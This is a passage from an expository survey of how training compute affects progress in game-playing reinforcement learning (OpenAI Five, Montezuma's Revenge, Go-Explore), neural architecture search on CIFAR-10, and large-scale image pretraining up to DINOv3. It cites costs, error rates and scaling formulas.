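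In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, by two games to none. It then won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against the public, although human players abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. It could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. OpenAI had tried training it with up to 25. After several weeks it played at about the 95th percentile of human players with those heroes, but it was improving too slowly to reach professional level before the match.

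OpenAI attributed the victory mainly to compute. An earlier version had lost to professionals in August 2018. The winning version had eight times as much training compute and beat that earlier version in 99.9 percent of games. OpenAI warned that this comparison favours the newer version, because the game had changed since the older one was trained.

It is less clear how much compute the skill required. Berner and colleagues changed the code and the game settings throughout the ten-month project, adapting the existing network each time. Afterwards they trained a new network from scratch with the final settings. It used 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the original amount, and won over 98 percent of its games against OpenAI Five. The original total therefore includes a lot of compute spent while the developers were still finding out how to train the system.

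More hardware also brought diminishing returns. Early in training, a batch of experience eight times as large let the system reach a given skill level about 2.5 times as fast, so the same result took roughly three times as much compute. Extra compute helped mostly by supplying new games. When the system trained on each piece of experience two or three times, learning took about twice as long, and with eight uses it sometimes failed to learn competent play.

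Although the simulator could determine the winner, Berner and colleagues also rewarded OpenAI Five for events such as collecting resources, and they found the extra rewards important for successful training. Team members who knew Dota 2 had chosen these rewards at the start, so OpenAI Five needed human knowledge of the game to learn from such long matches.

### When random play finds no reward

Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, collected failures of reinforcement learning three months before OpenAI published its chart. He complained, among other things, that these methods needed too much experience. A leading program for Atari games took about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to match people on the median game, while most people learn such games in minutes. Irpan conceded that this matters less in games, where experience is easy to generate, but he thought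 most real settings were different.

For Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, being able to simulate many games was not enough. The player explores rooms full of hazards, and the first reward is a key. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down another ladder, jump over an enemy and climb a third ladder to get the key. Researchers call such rewards sparse because nearly all actions earn nothing.

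Reinforcement learning usually begins with random actions and strengthens whatever led to reward, so it has nothing to strengthen until the program reaches its first reward. Suppose the first reward in a game took 50 correct choices in a row, and a random player got each one right half the time. The player would succeed about once in 10^15 attempts. A thousand times more compute would allow for only ten more choices.

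Like Montezuma's Revenge, Go has sparse rewards, with the only one coming at the end of the game. But a program learning Go by self-play has help that is missing in Montezuma's Revenge. One side wins every game, however badly both play, and the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. AlphaGo Zero's search also provides a training target for every move.

DeepMind's DQN scored zero on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after 200 million frames. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that standard methods scored at most 2,500 points with up to 22 billion frames, almost 12 years of continuous play. Methods that added a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations averaged up to about 11,500. Ecoffet and colleagues suspected that these methods abandoned promising areas and then had no bonus left for returning to them. The random actions that the programs used to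 explore could also disrupt the long, exact route to a place they had already found.

Go-Explore keeps an archive of situations it has reached. It tells them apart by shrinking the screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels. It picks a situation from the archive, restores the game to that point, takes up to 100 mostly random actions, and saves anything new. This stage uses no neural network. Afterwards, a network learns to reproduce the best routes in a version of the game with some randomness added.

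The resulting networks averaged 43,763 points without special knowledge of the game, more than a human expert's 34,900. The exploration stage solved the first level in 57 of 100 runs. Those runs took 640 million frames on average, or 10.8 hours on one machine with 22 processor cores. Other methods had failed with 22 billion frames, about 34 times as many. The comparison favors Go-Explore, however, because it could restore saved positions, while the other methods had to play their way back to them. Restoring positions cut the number of simulated steps by at least a factor of ten.

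The game's score was also an imperfect guide. In 51 of the 57 successful runs, the highest-scoring route exploited a bug that makes valuable gems keep appearing in one room. Ecoffet and colleagues removed those routes before training the networks.

Uber announced its team's results in November 2018, before the paper came out. Irpan (2018) objected that the method either reset the game to a chosen position or replayed a fixed list of actions, which works only if the game responds identically every time. The method was also first tested with less randomness than the methods Uber compared it with. The headline score of 2 million points relied on information about the room, the level and the player's position. Irpan thought Atari games were useful mainly as stand-ins for environments a program knows little about, many of which can't be reset to an earlier state.

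He also doubted that adding randomness later would always fix a solution learned without it. His example was an archer who can aim at a tiny target worth 100 points or a larger one worth 50. The tiny target is the better choice in still air but almost impossible to hit in strong wind, so a program that learned in still air would have practised aiming at the wrong target.

Ecoffet and colleagues added the missing randomness to their tests and defended resets during training. They argued that developers often train robots in simulators anyway and care only whether the final policy is reliable. AlphaGo Zero's search also returns to earlier positions constantly, and few people object. Irpan would answer that people accept almost any method for a grand challenge like Go, but use Atari to find methods for other problems. A later version of Ecoffet and colleagues' method, in *First return, then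 explore* (2020), could return to a situation by playing its way there. It ran on 16 machines, each with a GPU, while the version that restored saved positions needed one machine without a GPU.

### Predictable gains in simulated control

Simulated robots usually get rewards far more often than a player of Montezuma's Revenge, but frequent rewards can lead to a poor solution. Irpan described a two-legged simulated robot that earned reward for speed and learned to move forward on its back. After that, most of its new experience came from moving this way. Two years later, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that better algorithms had dealt with most of the problems on Irpan's list.

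By 2025 researchers could also forecast some of the gains. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, studied value-based methods, which learn to estimate the future reward of each action. Unlike the method behind OpenAI Five, these can learn from old experience, so a developer can use compute to train on the same data more often. If σ is the number of updates for each step of new experience, the experience needed to reach a given score is approximately

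D = D_min + (β/σ)^α

where D_min, α and β are fitted constants. The table shows how this works with made-up numbers, where D_min is 100,000 steps and the second term is 300,000/σ. It assumes a fixed model and a fixed amount of data in each update.

| Updates per step of experience | Steps of experience needed | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400,000 | 1 |
| 3 | 200,000 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 130,000 | 3.3 |
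| 30 | 110,000 | 8.3 |

Going from one update to three halves the experience needed and takes 1.5 times as much compute. Going from 10 to 30 saves only 15 percent of the experience and takes 2.5 times as much compute. Even with unlimited updates, at least 100,000 steps of experience would be needed.

Rybkin and colleagues tested three algorithms on several collections of simulated tasks. Curves fitted to smaller runs predicted how much data and compute larger runs would need. Raising only the number of updates can make learning worse, so they also had to adjust the size of each update and the amount of data in it. These settings followed predictable rules too. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) adds model size and addresses how to divide a compute budget between a larger network and more updates.

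Larger networks had long brought little benefit in reinforcement learning, and most papers used two to five layers. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang and Bortkiewicz, 2025) tested networks with up to 1,024. Its simulated robots received no rewards or demonstrations and had to learn to reach whatever goal they were given. Greater depth improved performance by a factor of 2 to 50, depending on the task, and led to new kinds of behaviour. However, a network with 1,024 layers does about 256 times as much arithmetic per step as one with four layers of the same width. The learning method compares situations that followed an action with situations that did not, so even an attempt that misses its goal provides a training signal. This avoids part of the difficulty in Montezuma's Revenge, although the robot still has to find its way to new situations.

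Even with a simulator, then, more compute helps only if the program can reach a training signal from its starting point. Self-play provides that signal in Go, and human designers provided it in Dota 2. Translation and image recognition can use existing datasets instead of a simulator, but for trial and error on the scale of these games, a simulator is close to necessary. OpenAI acknowledged that so much experience can be impractical to obtain outside a simulation, and the minimum in Rybkin and colleagues' formula limits how far repeated training on old experience can replace new experience.

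## Neural architecture search on CIFAR-10

Like self-play, architecture search learns by trial and error, but each trial is a training run instead of a game. A program proposes a design for a neural network, trains the network, measures how well it does and proposes another. In both techniques, the computer carries out the whole trial, so more compute brings more experience. Merity gives both as examples of techniques that could use vast compute.

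A network's architecture is how many layers it has, what each layer calculates, and which layers pass results to which. Training adjusts the network's parameters but does not change its architecture, so a person or a program has to choose the architecture first. In convolutional networks, most layers slide small filters across the image.

Most early searches used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Each picture belongs to one of ten classes of common objects. Researchers train on 50,000 of them and test on the other 10,000. Training on such small pictures takes little enough compute for a search to try thousands of designs.

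### How Zoph and Le searched

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one network, the controller, to design others. The controller generates a design one choice at a time, and each choice depends on the earlier ones. For each layer, it selects the filter height and width (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels each), the number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64), and which earlier layers feed into the new one. The filter settings alone allow 64 versions of each layer, or about 10^27 designs for a 15-layer network.

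The program then builds the proposed network and trains it with 50 passes through 45,000 of the training pictures. It uses the remaining 5,000, the validation set, only to measure accuracy. The reward R is the cube of the best validation accuracy from the last five passes. Cubing widens the gap between good and very good designs.

The reward changes the controller's parameters in the direction

(R − b) · ∇ log P

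where P is the probability that the controller gave to the design, ∇ log P is the direction that raises this probability fastest, and b is a moving average of earlier results. A design that beats the average becomes more likely, and one that falls short becomes less likely. Zoph and Le trained 800 networks at a time on 800 GPUs. The controller began with six layers and added two after every 1,600 designs.

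After evaluating 12,800 designs, "Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning" took the one with the best validation accuracy, tried several training settings for it, trained it fully and measured its error on the test images.

OpenAI estimated the cost by both of its methods. Counting operations gives

50 passes × 50,000 pictures × 10^10 steps × 12,800 networks × 2 × 3 ≈ 1.9 × 10^21 operations

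or 22 petaflop/s-days. Since each network trained on 45,000 pictures, 20 is slightly more accurate. Counting hardware gives

800 GPUs × 28 days × 0.0042 petaflop/s × 0.33 ≈ 31 petaflop/s-days

The length of the search is uncertain. Google's follow-up paper also gives 28 days, but *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of 1,000 papers, gives two weeks, which would halve the second estimate.

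By OpenAI's estimates, the search used about 250 to 350 times as much compute as the Transformer paper. Each of the 12,800 networks took only about a third of the compute of AlexNet, but the total was large because every reward required a complete training run.

The search roughly matched human designers. Its best 15-layer network had a test error of 5.50 percent. With two pooling layers, which shrink the image, the controller designed a 39-layer network with an error of 4.47 percent. DenseNet, a hand-designed network, did better than that in both an older version (3.74 percent) and a newer one (3.46 percent). Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer of the 39-layer network by hand, which lowered its error to 3.65 percent. They claimed to have beaten the older DenseNet and said the comparison with the newer one was inexact, because it saved parameters with a technique they had not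 used.

### Cheaper searches and lower errors

The controller started with a lot of human knowledge, including the list of filter sizes and the placing of the pooling layers. *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (Real, Moore and colleagues, 2017) supplied much less. The search began with 1,000 single-layer networks without convolutions. A worker program repeatedly picked two networks at random, deleted the less accurate one, and copied the other with a random change, such as an extra layer. After 4 × 10^20 FLOP (about 4.6 petaflop/s-days), the best network had an error of 5.4 percent. Evolution had rediscovered convolutional networks, but DenseNet was clearly more accurate.

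Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) reached lower errors with a narrower search in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*. They fixed the overall layout by hand and searched only for two small building blocks, or cells, which they stacked many times. The controller assembled the cells from 13 operations that were already common in successful networks. The search ran on 500 GPUs for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days (the paper's footnote mistakenly calls them GPU-hours), compared with 22,400 for the original search. The best network, NASNet-A, had an error of 2.40 percent, compared with 2.56 percent for Shake-Shake, a hand-designed network.

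Both of those figures include cutout, a training technique that blanks out a random square in each picture and is unrelated to the architecture search. Without cutout, the same NASNet-A had an error of 2.97 percent and the same Shake-Shake network 2.86 percent, which put the hand-designed network ahead instead.

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) used evolution to search for similar cells, deleting the oldest network in the population instead of a weak one. An architecture that scored well by luck therefore disappears unless its descendants also train well. The resulting AmoebaNet-B had an error of 2.13 percent, against 2.31 percent for the best hand-designed network in the paper's comparison.

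Like Zoph and Le's original search, the NASNet and AmoebaNet searches trained every candidate from scratch. In 2018, ENAS and DARTS avoided this through weight sharing. Both train one large network that contains all the candidate designs, and each candidate uses that network's parameters. ENAS still uses a controller to choose among the designs. DARTS mixes the possible operations in adjustable proportions, learns the proportions by gradient descent, as it does the parameters, and then keeps the operations with the largest proportions.

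The table uses small networks where possible. All the results except those in the first two rows use cutout. Li and Talwalkar ran the last two searches and reported most of the figures in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019).

| Method | Cost of the search | Parameters (millions) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's controller | 22,400 GPU-days | 37.4 | 3.65% |
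| Large-scale evolution | 4.6 petaflop/s-days | 5.4 | 5.4% |
| NASNet-A | 2,000 GPU-days | 3.3 | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-B | about 3,150 GPU-days | 2.8 | 2.55% |
| ENAS | 0.5 GPU-days | 4.6 | 2.89% |
| DARTS | 5 GPU-days | 3.3 | 2.76% |
| Random search with early stopping | 9 GPU-days | 2.2 | 3.03% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 9.7 GPU-days | 4.3 | 2.85% |

The GPU times are only roughly comparable, because the GPUs differed. The figure for AmoebaNet-B is for one of the team's standard runs on 450 GPUs, but AmoebaNet-B itself came from a separate search on other chips. The ENAS figure covers a single attempt. DARTS reports that repeating ENAS took six GPU-days and gave an error of 2.91 percent.

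Even so, DARTS used about 1/600 of the GPU time listed for AmoebaNet-B and was only 0.21 percentage points less accurate. This suggests that most of the compute in the compute-heavy searches added very little accuracy, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compute, since the methods and the sets of possible designs also differed.

### Random designs as a baseline

Li and Talwalkar tested whether the way these methods choose which design to try next improves results much. Earlier comparisons had made random choice look weak by trying few random designs. The ENAS paper had tested one, and the DARTS paper 24. Li and Talwalkar began training more than 700 random designs and stopped the weak ones early, using about as much compute as their own DARTS run. The best design had an average error of 3.03 percent, and its best training run reached 2.85 percent, slightly better than the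 published ENAS result.

Random choice with weight sharing did better still, with an average error of 2.85 percent. With the first settings, the designs it selected averaged 3.45 percent in preliminary training, and the researchers had to adjust the settings to bring this down to 3.03 percent. When they repeated the final method with new random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices (such as the starting values of the parameters), the average over six runs was 2.92 percent. They also checked 12 papers on new search methods from leading conferences and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

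*Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) gives one explanation for the success of random search. A network's performance usually depends heavily on only a few of its settings. Random trials cover many values of those few, whichever they are, so a more elaborate method gains less over random search.

Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) used an easier test in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, comparing each search method with a single random design from the same set of possible designs. They repeated this ten times and trained all the resulting designs in the same way. On CIFAR-10, the random designs averaged 96.48 percent accuracy. DARTS, ENAS and NAO beat that average by 0.14 to 0.38 percentage points, and BayesNAS was about half a point below it.

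They traced part of the problem to weight sharing. In a smaller set of designs whose performance after full training was known, they compared the true ranking with the ranking under shared parameters. The rank correlation was 0.195, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With that correlation, the shared-parameter ranking put two randomly chosen designs in the right order about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Weight sharing cut the compute needed to score a design by a factor of thousands, but it also made the score much less informative.

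Later work found the same weakness but disagreed about how serious it was. In one test in *To Share or Not To Share* (2020), a search guided by weight sharing had a 61 percent chance of beating random search in the same amount of time. *An Analysis of Super-Net Heuristics in Weight-Sharing NAS* (Yu, Ranftl and Salzmann, 2021) found that several common tricks for training the shared network made its rankings worse, but that with proper settings the rankings were good enough for random search to compete with far more complex methods.

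### Search, search space, recipe and seed

A published error rate depends on more than the search method, including which designs were possible and how they were trained. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) separated the effect of the search from the rest in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*. They ran eight search methods on five image datasets and compared each method's average result with the average of eight designs picked at random from the same set of possible designs and trained the same way. The search did worse than the random designs in 13 of the 40 comparisons.

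Their other experiments used the designs that DARTS chooses from. The table gives the size of each effect on CIFAR-10.

| What changed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| The most elaborate training recipe instead of the simplest | over 3 points |
| Search instead of random designs | at most 0.69 points |
| The usual operations instead of a deliberately poor selection | 0.18 points |
| A different random seed for the same design | 0.13 points on average, 0.39 at most |

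By this measure the training recipe mattered most by far. Yang and colleagues trained eight random designs with the best recipe, and the best of them had an error of 1.85 percent, lower than AmoebaNet-B's, without any architecture search. The recipes produced similar gains on ResNet-50, an older hand-designed network.

Some of the recipe's gain also came from extra compute. The elaborate recipe trained a wider network for 1,500 passes through the images, while the simple one stopped at 600. Training a wider final network for longer was apparently a better use of spare compute than searching longer for a different network.

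The search space, the set of possible designs defined by people, probably mattered too, but its effect is harder to measure. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space, and even the worst had an accuracy of 96.18 percent. Because swapping in poor operations lowered accuracy so little, they credited the overall structure of the cells, which people had designed. Changing the number of cells, which people also chose, affected accuracy more than choosing a different cell.

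The seed has a small effect in absolute terms, but a large one compared with the differences between competing search methods. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 designs with two different seeds, the rank correlation between the results was only 0.48. A paper that reports the best of several runs may therefore be reporting a lucky seed. Lindauer and Hutter, among others, pointed out in 2019 that different search spaces and complicated training recipes made published methods very hard to compare.

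### The case for searching

These tests are weaker evidence against searches that use a lot of compute than against those that use little. Yang and colleagues included only methods that took less than four GPU-days, and nearly all of them relied on weight sharing. When Yu, Sciuto and colleagues trained the candidates separately, search beat random choice by a significant margin.

Google's teams had made that comparison on a large scale. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each under the same conditions, and found with high confidence that random search did worst. In the NASNet study, the controller's best network was more than a percentage point more accurate than the best one found by random search. However, those networks had trained for only 20 passes over the data, and the gap might have shrunk with full training.

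*Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) tested random search on NASBench-101, a collection of about 423,000 small network designs with known results on CIFAR-10. After trying 2,000 designs, random search averaged 93.66 percent accuracy, below the 94.18 percent of the best available design.

The defenders' best evidence is that the designs worked on other tasks. Zoph and colleagues stacked more of the cells they had found on CIFAR-10 and trained the resulting network, NASNet-A, from scratch on ImageNet, whose pictures are much larger and more varied. It classified 82.7 percent of the pictures correctly, 1.2 points more than the best published hand-designed network. An unpublished hand-designed network, SENet, matched its accuracy but needed nearly twice as many operations per picture. A version of NASNet-A small enough for phones scored 74.0 percent, against 70.9 percent for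 a hand-designed network that needed a similar amount of computation.

A design that only exploited quirks of CIFAR-10 should not have transferred well to ImageNet. But a random cell from the same search space might have transferred well too, so the ImageNet results do not show whether the search or the search space was responsible.

A search can also be more worthwhile in practice than its accuracy gain suggests. Real and colleagues argued that people may use a good design so often that the compute used to find it hardly matters. Models on phones also face limits on speed. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) points out that developers often need a model that runs in a specific time, and that only a small percentage of designs come close to it. A random search therefore has to discard most of its proposals before training any of them.

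Li and Talwalkar's random search used compute to try hundreds of designs and keep the best, and it beat the earlier baseline of 24 random designs by 0.26 points. This result is evidence against elaborate ways of choosing the next design, but it doesn't show that compute was useless. The comparison by Yang and colleagues is stronger evidence against using compute, because their random designs involved no search.

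### The ceiling on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 left little room for any method to stand out. The version of DenseNet that Zoph and Le claimed to beat already misclassified only 374 of the 10,000 test pictures. AmoebaNet-B misclassified 213, 18 fewer than the best hand-designed network. If the test set is a random sample of possible pictures, an error rate near 2 percent has a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points, or 14 pictures. Testing both networks on the same pictures removes some of this noise, but a lead of 18 is still weak evidence that AmoebaNet-B is better.

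Wrong labels would lower the maximum accuracy further. If even 50 test images were mislabeled, a perfect classifier would score half a percentage point lower, a drop nearly three times the size of AmoebaNet-B's lead.

The narrow range of designs explains why more search brought so little. The 214 random designs had an average accuracy of 97.03 percent and a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Suppose that such accuracies follow a bell curve and that a search always recognises the best design it has tried. The expected result would then rise as follows:

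| Random designs tried | Expected accuracy of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% |
| 10 | 97.4% |
| 100 | 97.6% |
| 1,000 | 97.8% |
| 10,000 | 97.9% |

Going from 10 designs to 10,000 takes a thousand times the compute and gains about half a point. The true gain would be smaller, because some of the spread comes from random seeds, and a design that won partly through a lucky seed would lose that advantage when retrained. A better search method could find good designs faster, but it would still be choosing from the same designs. Real and colleagues saw signs of such a limit when evolution and reinforcement learning seemed to approach the same final accuracy, though evolution got there about twice as fast.

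Architecture search had two of the features that made self-play successful, an endless supply of trials and an automatic score, but it had little room for improvement. AlphaGo Zero could keep gaining as long as there were stronger ways to play Go, while a network designer on CIFAR-10 was competing for the last two or three percent of accuracy. The early searches showed that a program could match expert designers, which few people had expected, but spending more compute on them soon brought steeply diminishing returns in image recognition.

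### Searches with AI agents

More recent systems use AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps, for part of the design work. An agent could in principle search using knowledge from thousands of papers, which a controller that starts from random choices cannot do.

*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) compares regularized evolution, the method behind AmoebaNet, with random search and with GDAS, a method that adjusts the choices gradually. Its system, AgentNAS, starts from a complete design with slots for alternative components and normally uses evolution to fill them. All three methods used the same starting design and training recipe. Evolution found the best network on three tasks and random search on the other three.

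They concluded that the system's gains did not depend on evolution and that its search space probably contained many strong designs. Li and Talwalkar's finding therefore seems to hold for at least one agent-based system. The gains had to come mainly from the starting design, the choice of slots or the training recipe. People supplied all three in NASNet and DARTS. If agents can supply them reliably for unfamiliar tasks, compute will be used for the choices that made the most difference on CIFAR-10, and the small gains from searching longer within a fixed space will matter less.

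## Training image models on hundreds of millions of pictures

Architecture search changed the network but not the training pictures, and most image researchers had been doing the same. Between 2012 and 2017, networks grew and chips became more powerful, but the largest commonly used training set was still ImageNet, with about 1.3 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) trained networks on 300 million pictures.

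Sun and colleagues took their pictures from JFT-300M, a private Google collection. An algorithm had labelled the pictures using signals from the web, and about 20 percent of the labels were wrong. They first trained a 101-layer convolutional network to predict these labels (pretraining), then trained it further on a smaller, cleaner collection for the task they cared about (fine-tuning).

One such task was object detection, which means finding and naming the objects in a picture. The team repeated the pretraining on random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million pictures. Detection scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pictures, so each tenfold increase raised them by about the same amount. But the model went through every sample four times, so thirty times as many pictures also took thirty times the compute, and the experiment can't separate the effect of more pictures from that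 of more compute.

Larger networks gained more from the extra pictures. With 300 million pictures instead of ImageNet's 1.3 million, the detection score rose by 3 points for a network with 152 layers but only 1.87 points for one with 50. In an earlier study, detection had leveled off at 100 million pictures, and Sun and colleagues suspected that the networks in that study were too small.

The full pretraining took two months on 50 GPUs and raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.5 to 79.2 percent. About a ninth of ImageNet's test pictures had near-duplicates in JFT-300M, but the gain was just as large without those test pictures.

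### Instagram and the Vision Transformer

A year later, Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018) at Facebook trained convolutional networks to predict the hashtags on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram pictures, in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*. Their best network reached 85.4 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 79.8 percent for the same design trained on ImageNet alone. One of their mid-sized networks needs 36 billion multiply-and-add steps per picture and processed about seven billion pictures during training, counting repeats. Its training used about 17 petaflop/s-days of compute by OpenAI's counting method.

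Accuracy again rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pictures, and faster for larger networks. The rise necessarily slowed as accuracy neared its maximum. But the gain from one billion to 3.5 billion pictures also fell below the trend on harder versions of ImageNet, with 5,000 and 9,000 classes, where accuracy was not near its maximum. Mahajan and colleagues thought their networks were too small for billions of pictures, which may explain the smaller gain.

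In 2020 Google researchers replaced the convolutional network with a Vision Transformer, or ViT, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. According to *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, ViT matched convolutional networks trained on JFT-300M using a quarter to half as much compute, and its performance showed no sign of levelling off over the range tested.

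That study is also relevant to the disagreement between Sutton and Brooks about built-in knowledge. Hybrids that put a convolutional network in front of the Transformer did slightly better than the plain Transformer with little compute, as Brooks would expect, but the advantage disappeared in larger models, as Sutton would expect.

### Why compute, model and data have to grow together

The formula E = F + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β) shows why. Training compute is roughly proportional to N, the number of parameters, times D, the number of pictures processed. In a made-up example, the floor F is zero, the last two terms are each 10 points, and both exponents are 0.5. Using 16 times the compute to train a model 16 times larger would cut the model-size term to 2.5 points and leave the other at 10, for a total of 12.5. Using it to process 16 times as many pictures would give the same total. With a model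 four times larger and four times as many pictures, both terms would fall to 5, for a total of 10.

In *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues found this pattern in practice. They trained models with 5 million to 2 billion parameters on up to 3 billion pictures. To test a model, they often froze it and trained only a simple classifier on its output, using ten labelled pictures per ImageNet class. The error of one model with 303 million parameters stopped falling at 27 percent when it was pretrained on 30 million pictures, but reached 19 percent with more pictures. A model with 5.5 million parameters did equally well however many pictures it was pretrained on. The largest models still improved when the pretraining data grew from one billion to three billion pictures.

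Larger models also learned more from each picture. In the ten-picture test, the smaller of those two models had to see nearly 100 times as many pictures as the larger one to do equally well. The larger model does about 49 times as much arithmetic per picture, so it reached the same result with about half the compute. After fine-tuning on all of ImageNet, the factor of 100 fell to about 20, so the larger model needed about two and a half times as much compute as the smaller one. Whether a larger model saves compute therefore depends on how people will use it.

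For the best model at each amount of compute, Zhai and colleagues fitted the curve

E = a·(C + d)^(−b) + c

where c is the floor and d adjusts for the fact that even a program with almost no compute can guess the most common class. Between the two ends, the error followed a power law over more than a hundredfold range of compute. The largest models fell behind it, which the team took as a sign of a ceiling on ImageNet.

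Their largest model, ViT-G/14, had nearly two billion parameters. Two years later, *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced ViT-22B, which had about twelve times as many. It trained for 177,000 steps on batches of about 65,000 pictures, each cut into 256 patches. At six operations per parameter per patch, this comes to 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 4,500 petaflop/s-days.

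| Network | Pretraining pictures | Compute | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (2017) | 300 million | 50 GPUs for two months | 79.2% |
| Instagram networks (2018) | up to 3.5 billion | about 17 petaflop/s-days for a mid-sized one | 85.4% for the best |
| ViT-H/14 (2020) | 300 million | 14 passes through the pictures | 88.55% |
| ViT-G/14 (2021) | 3 billion | over 10,000 core-days on Google's TPU chips | 90.45% |
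| ViT-22B (2023) | 4 billion | about 4,500 petaflop/s-days | 89.5%, frozen |

ViT-22B's lower score doesn't mean it was worse. ViT-G/14 scored 88.98 percent when frozen.

### After ImageNet accuracy flattened

Some of the answers that ImageNet marks wrong are right. Mahajan and colleagues showed five people every answer from a network that had been marked wrong, and counted it as right if at least four of them accepted it. This raised the accuracy of a network trained only on ImageNet from about 79.6 to 87.5 percent. The check could only raise the score, because nobody reviewed the answers already marked right.

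A relabelled version of the ImageNet test suggests the same. ViT-G/14 beat ViT-H/14 by 1.9 points on the original labels but by only 0.09 points on the new ones. Much of ViT-G/14's apparent gain may have come from learning how ImageNet's labellers tended to choose between acceptable answers.

Other tests had more headroom. ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual positions and settings, and ImageNet-A consists of photographs that earlier networks misclassified. Djolonga and colleagues compared frozen models of increasing size:

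| Model | Parameters | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 0.3 billion | 86.7% | 63.8% | 68.0% |
| ViT-G/14 | 1.8 billion | 89.0% | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| ViT-e/14 | 3.9 billion | 89.3% | 71.5% | 81.6% |
| ViT-22B | 21.7 billion | 89.5% | 74.3% | 83.8% |

From ViT-e to ViT-22B, errors fell by 2 percent on ImageNet, 10 percent on ObjectNet and 12 percent on ImageNet-A. Someone who looked only at ImageNet would conclude that the extra compute made almost no difference.

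ViT-22B was also better than ViT-e at estimating distances in street scenes. With a linear readout from the frozen network, its squared error was about a quarter lower. In segmentation, which assigns every pixel to an object or surface, ViT-22B beat ViT-G by 2.3 points when only a sixteenth of the labelled pictures were available, but the two models scored about the same with more labels.

### Image models in 2025 and 2026

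More recent work has concentrated on such pixel-level tasks. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta model with 6.7 billion parameters that learns mostly without labels. Training uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The student receives different crops of a picture and learns to match the teacher's output, so any picture can supply a training signal. The teacher's parameters slowly follow the student's.

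Training on more pictures did not always produce a better model. Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion Instagram pictures and selected 1.7 billion that covered a wide range of subjects evenly. They added pictures that resembled those in existing research collections, and some of the collections themselves. With the same number of training steps, a model trained on this mixture scored 87.2 percent on ImageNet, against 84.8 percent for one trained on the raw pool. On iNaturalist, which tests species recognition, the scores were 87.0 and 70.1 percent. Some of this gain probably came from choosing pictures similar to those in the tests.

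ImageNet accuracy rose throughout training, but segmentation got worse after about 200,000 steps, and the largest model ended up segmenting worse than it had early on. The network's description of each image patch had become less specific to that patch, so the description of a patch on one object increasingly resembled those of unrelated patches.

The remedy, Gram anchoring, uses an earlier version of the network from before the damage. If the rows of the matrix X describe the patches of one picture, each scaled to length one, then X·Xᵀ contains the similarity of every pair of patches. The added loss is

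‖X_S·X_Sᵀ − X_G·X_Gᵀ‖²

where S is the current network and G the earlier one. The descriptions can keep changing as long as the similarities between patches stay close to the earlier ones. Siméoni and colleagues added this loss after a million steps, and segmentation improved markedly within 10,000 more. Anyone who had measured the return to compute before this change would have found it negative for segmentation, because of a fault in the method and not because the task was exhausted.

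The DINOv3 paper reports that models that learn without labels have now reached the same plateau on ImageNet as other models. DINOv3's clearest lead was on pixel-level tasks. With the network frozen, it set records in object detection and segmentation.

By the same rule as for ViT-22B, DINOv3's first million training steps took about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1,700 petaflop/s-days, not counting the teacher. This is less compute than ViT-22B used and about as much as AlphaGo Zero used eight years earlier. Grok 4, released a month before DINOv3, used more than 3,000 times as much. Some other image models have trained on far more examples, including one cited by Siméoni and colleagues that trained on 86 billion picture-text pairs.

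Two papers from 2026 support different conclusions about scale. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* presents LingBot-Vision, which has 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 161 million pictures selected from two billion. It used less than a third as many training samples as DINOv3, and its developers put more emphasis on learning the boundaries of objects. Guo, Majumder and colleagues, in *Scalable In-Domain Self-Supervised Foundation Model for Dense Representation Transfer*, found that pretraining at larger scale consistently improved results on pixel-level tasks for close-up pictures of plants. Labelling every pixel by hand is expensive in that field, so learning without labels is more useful there than on ImageNet.

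### How many processors can share the work

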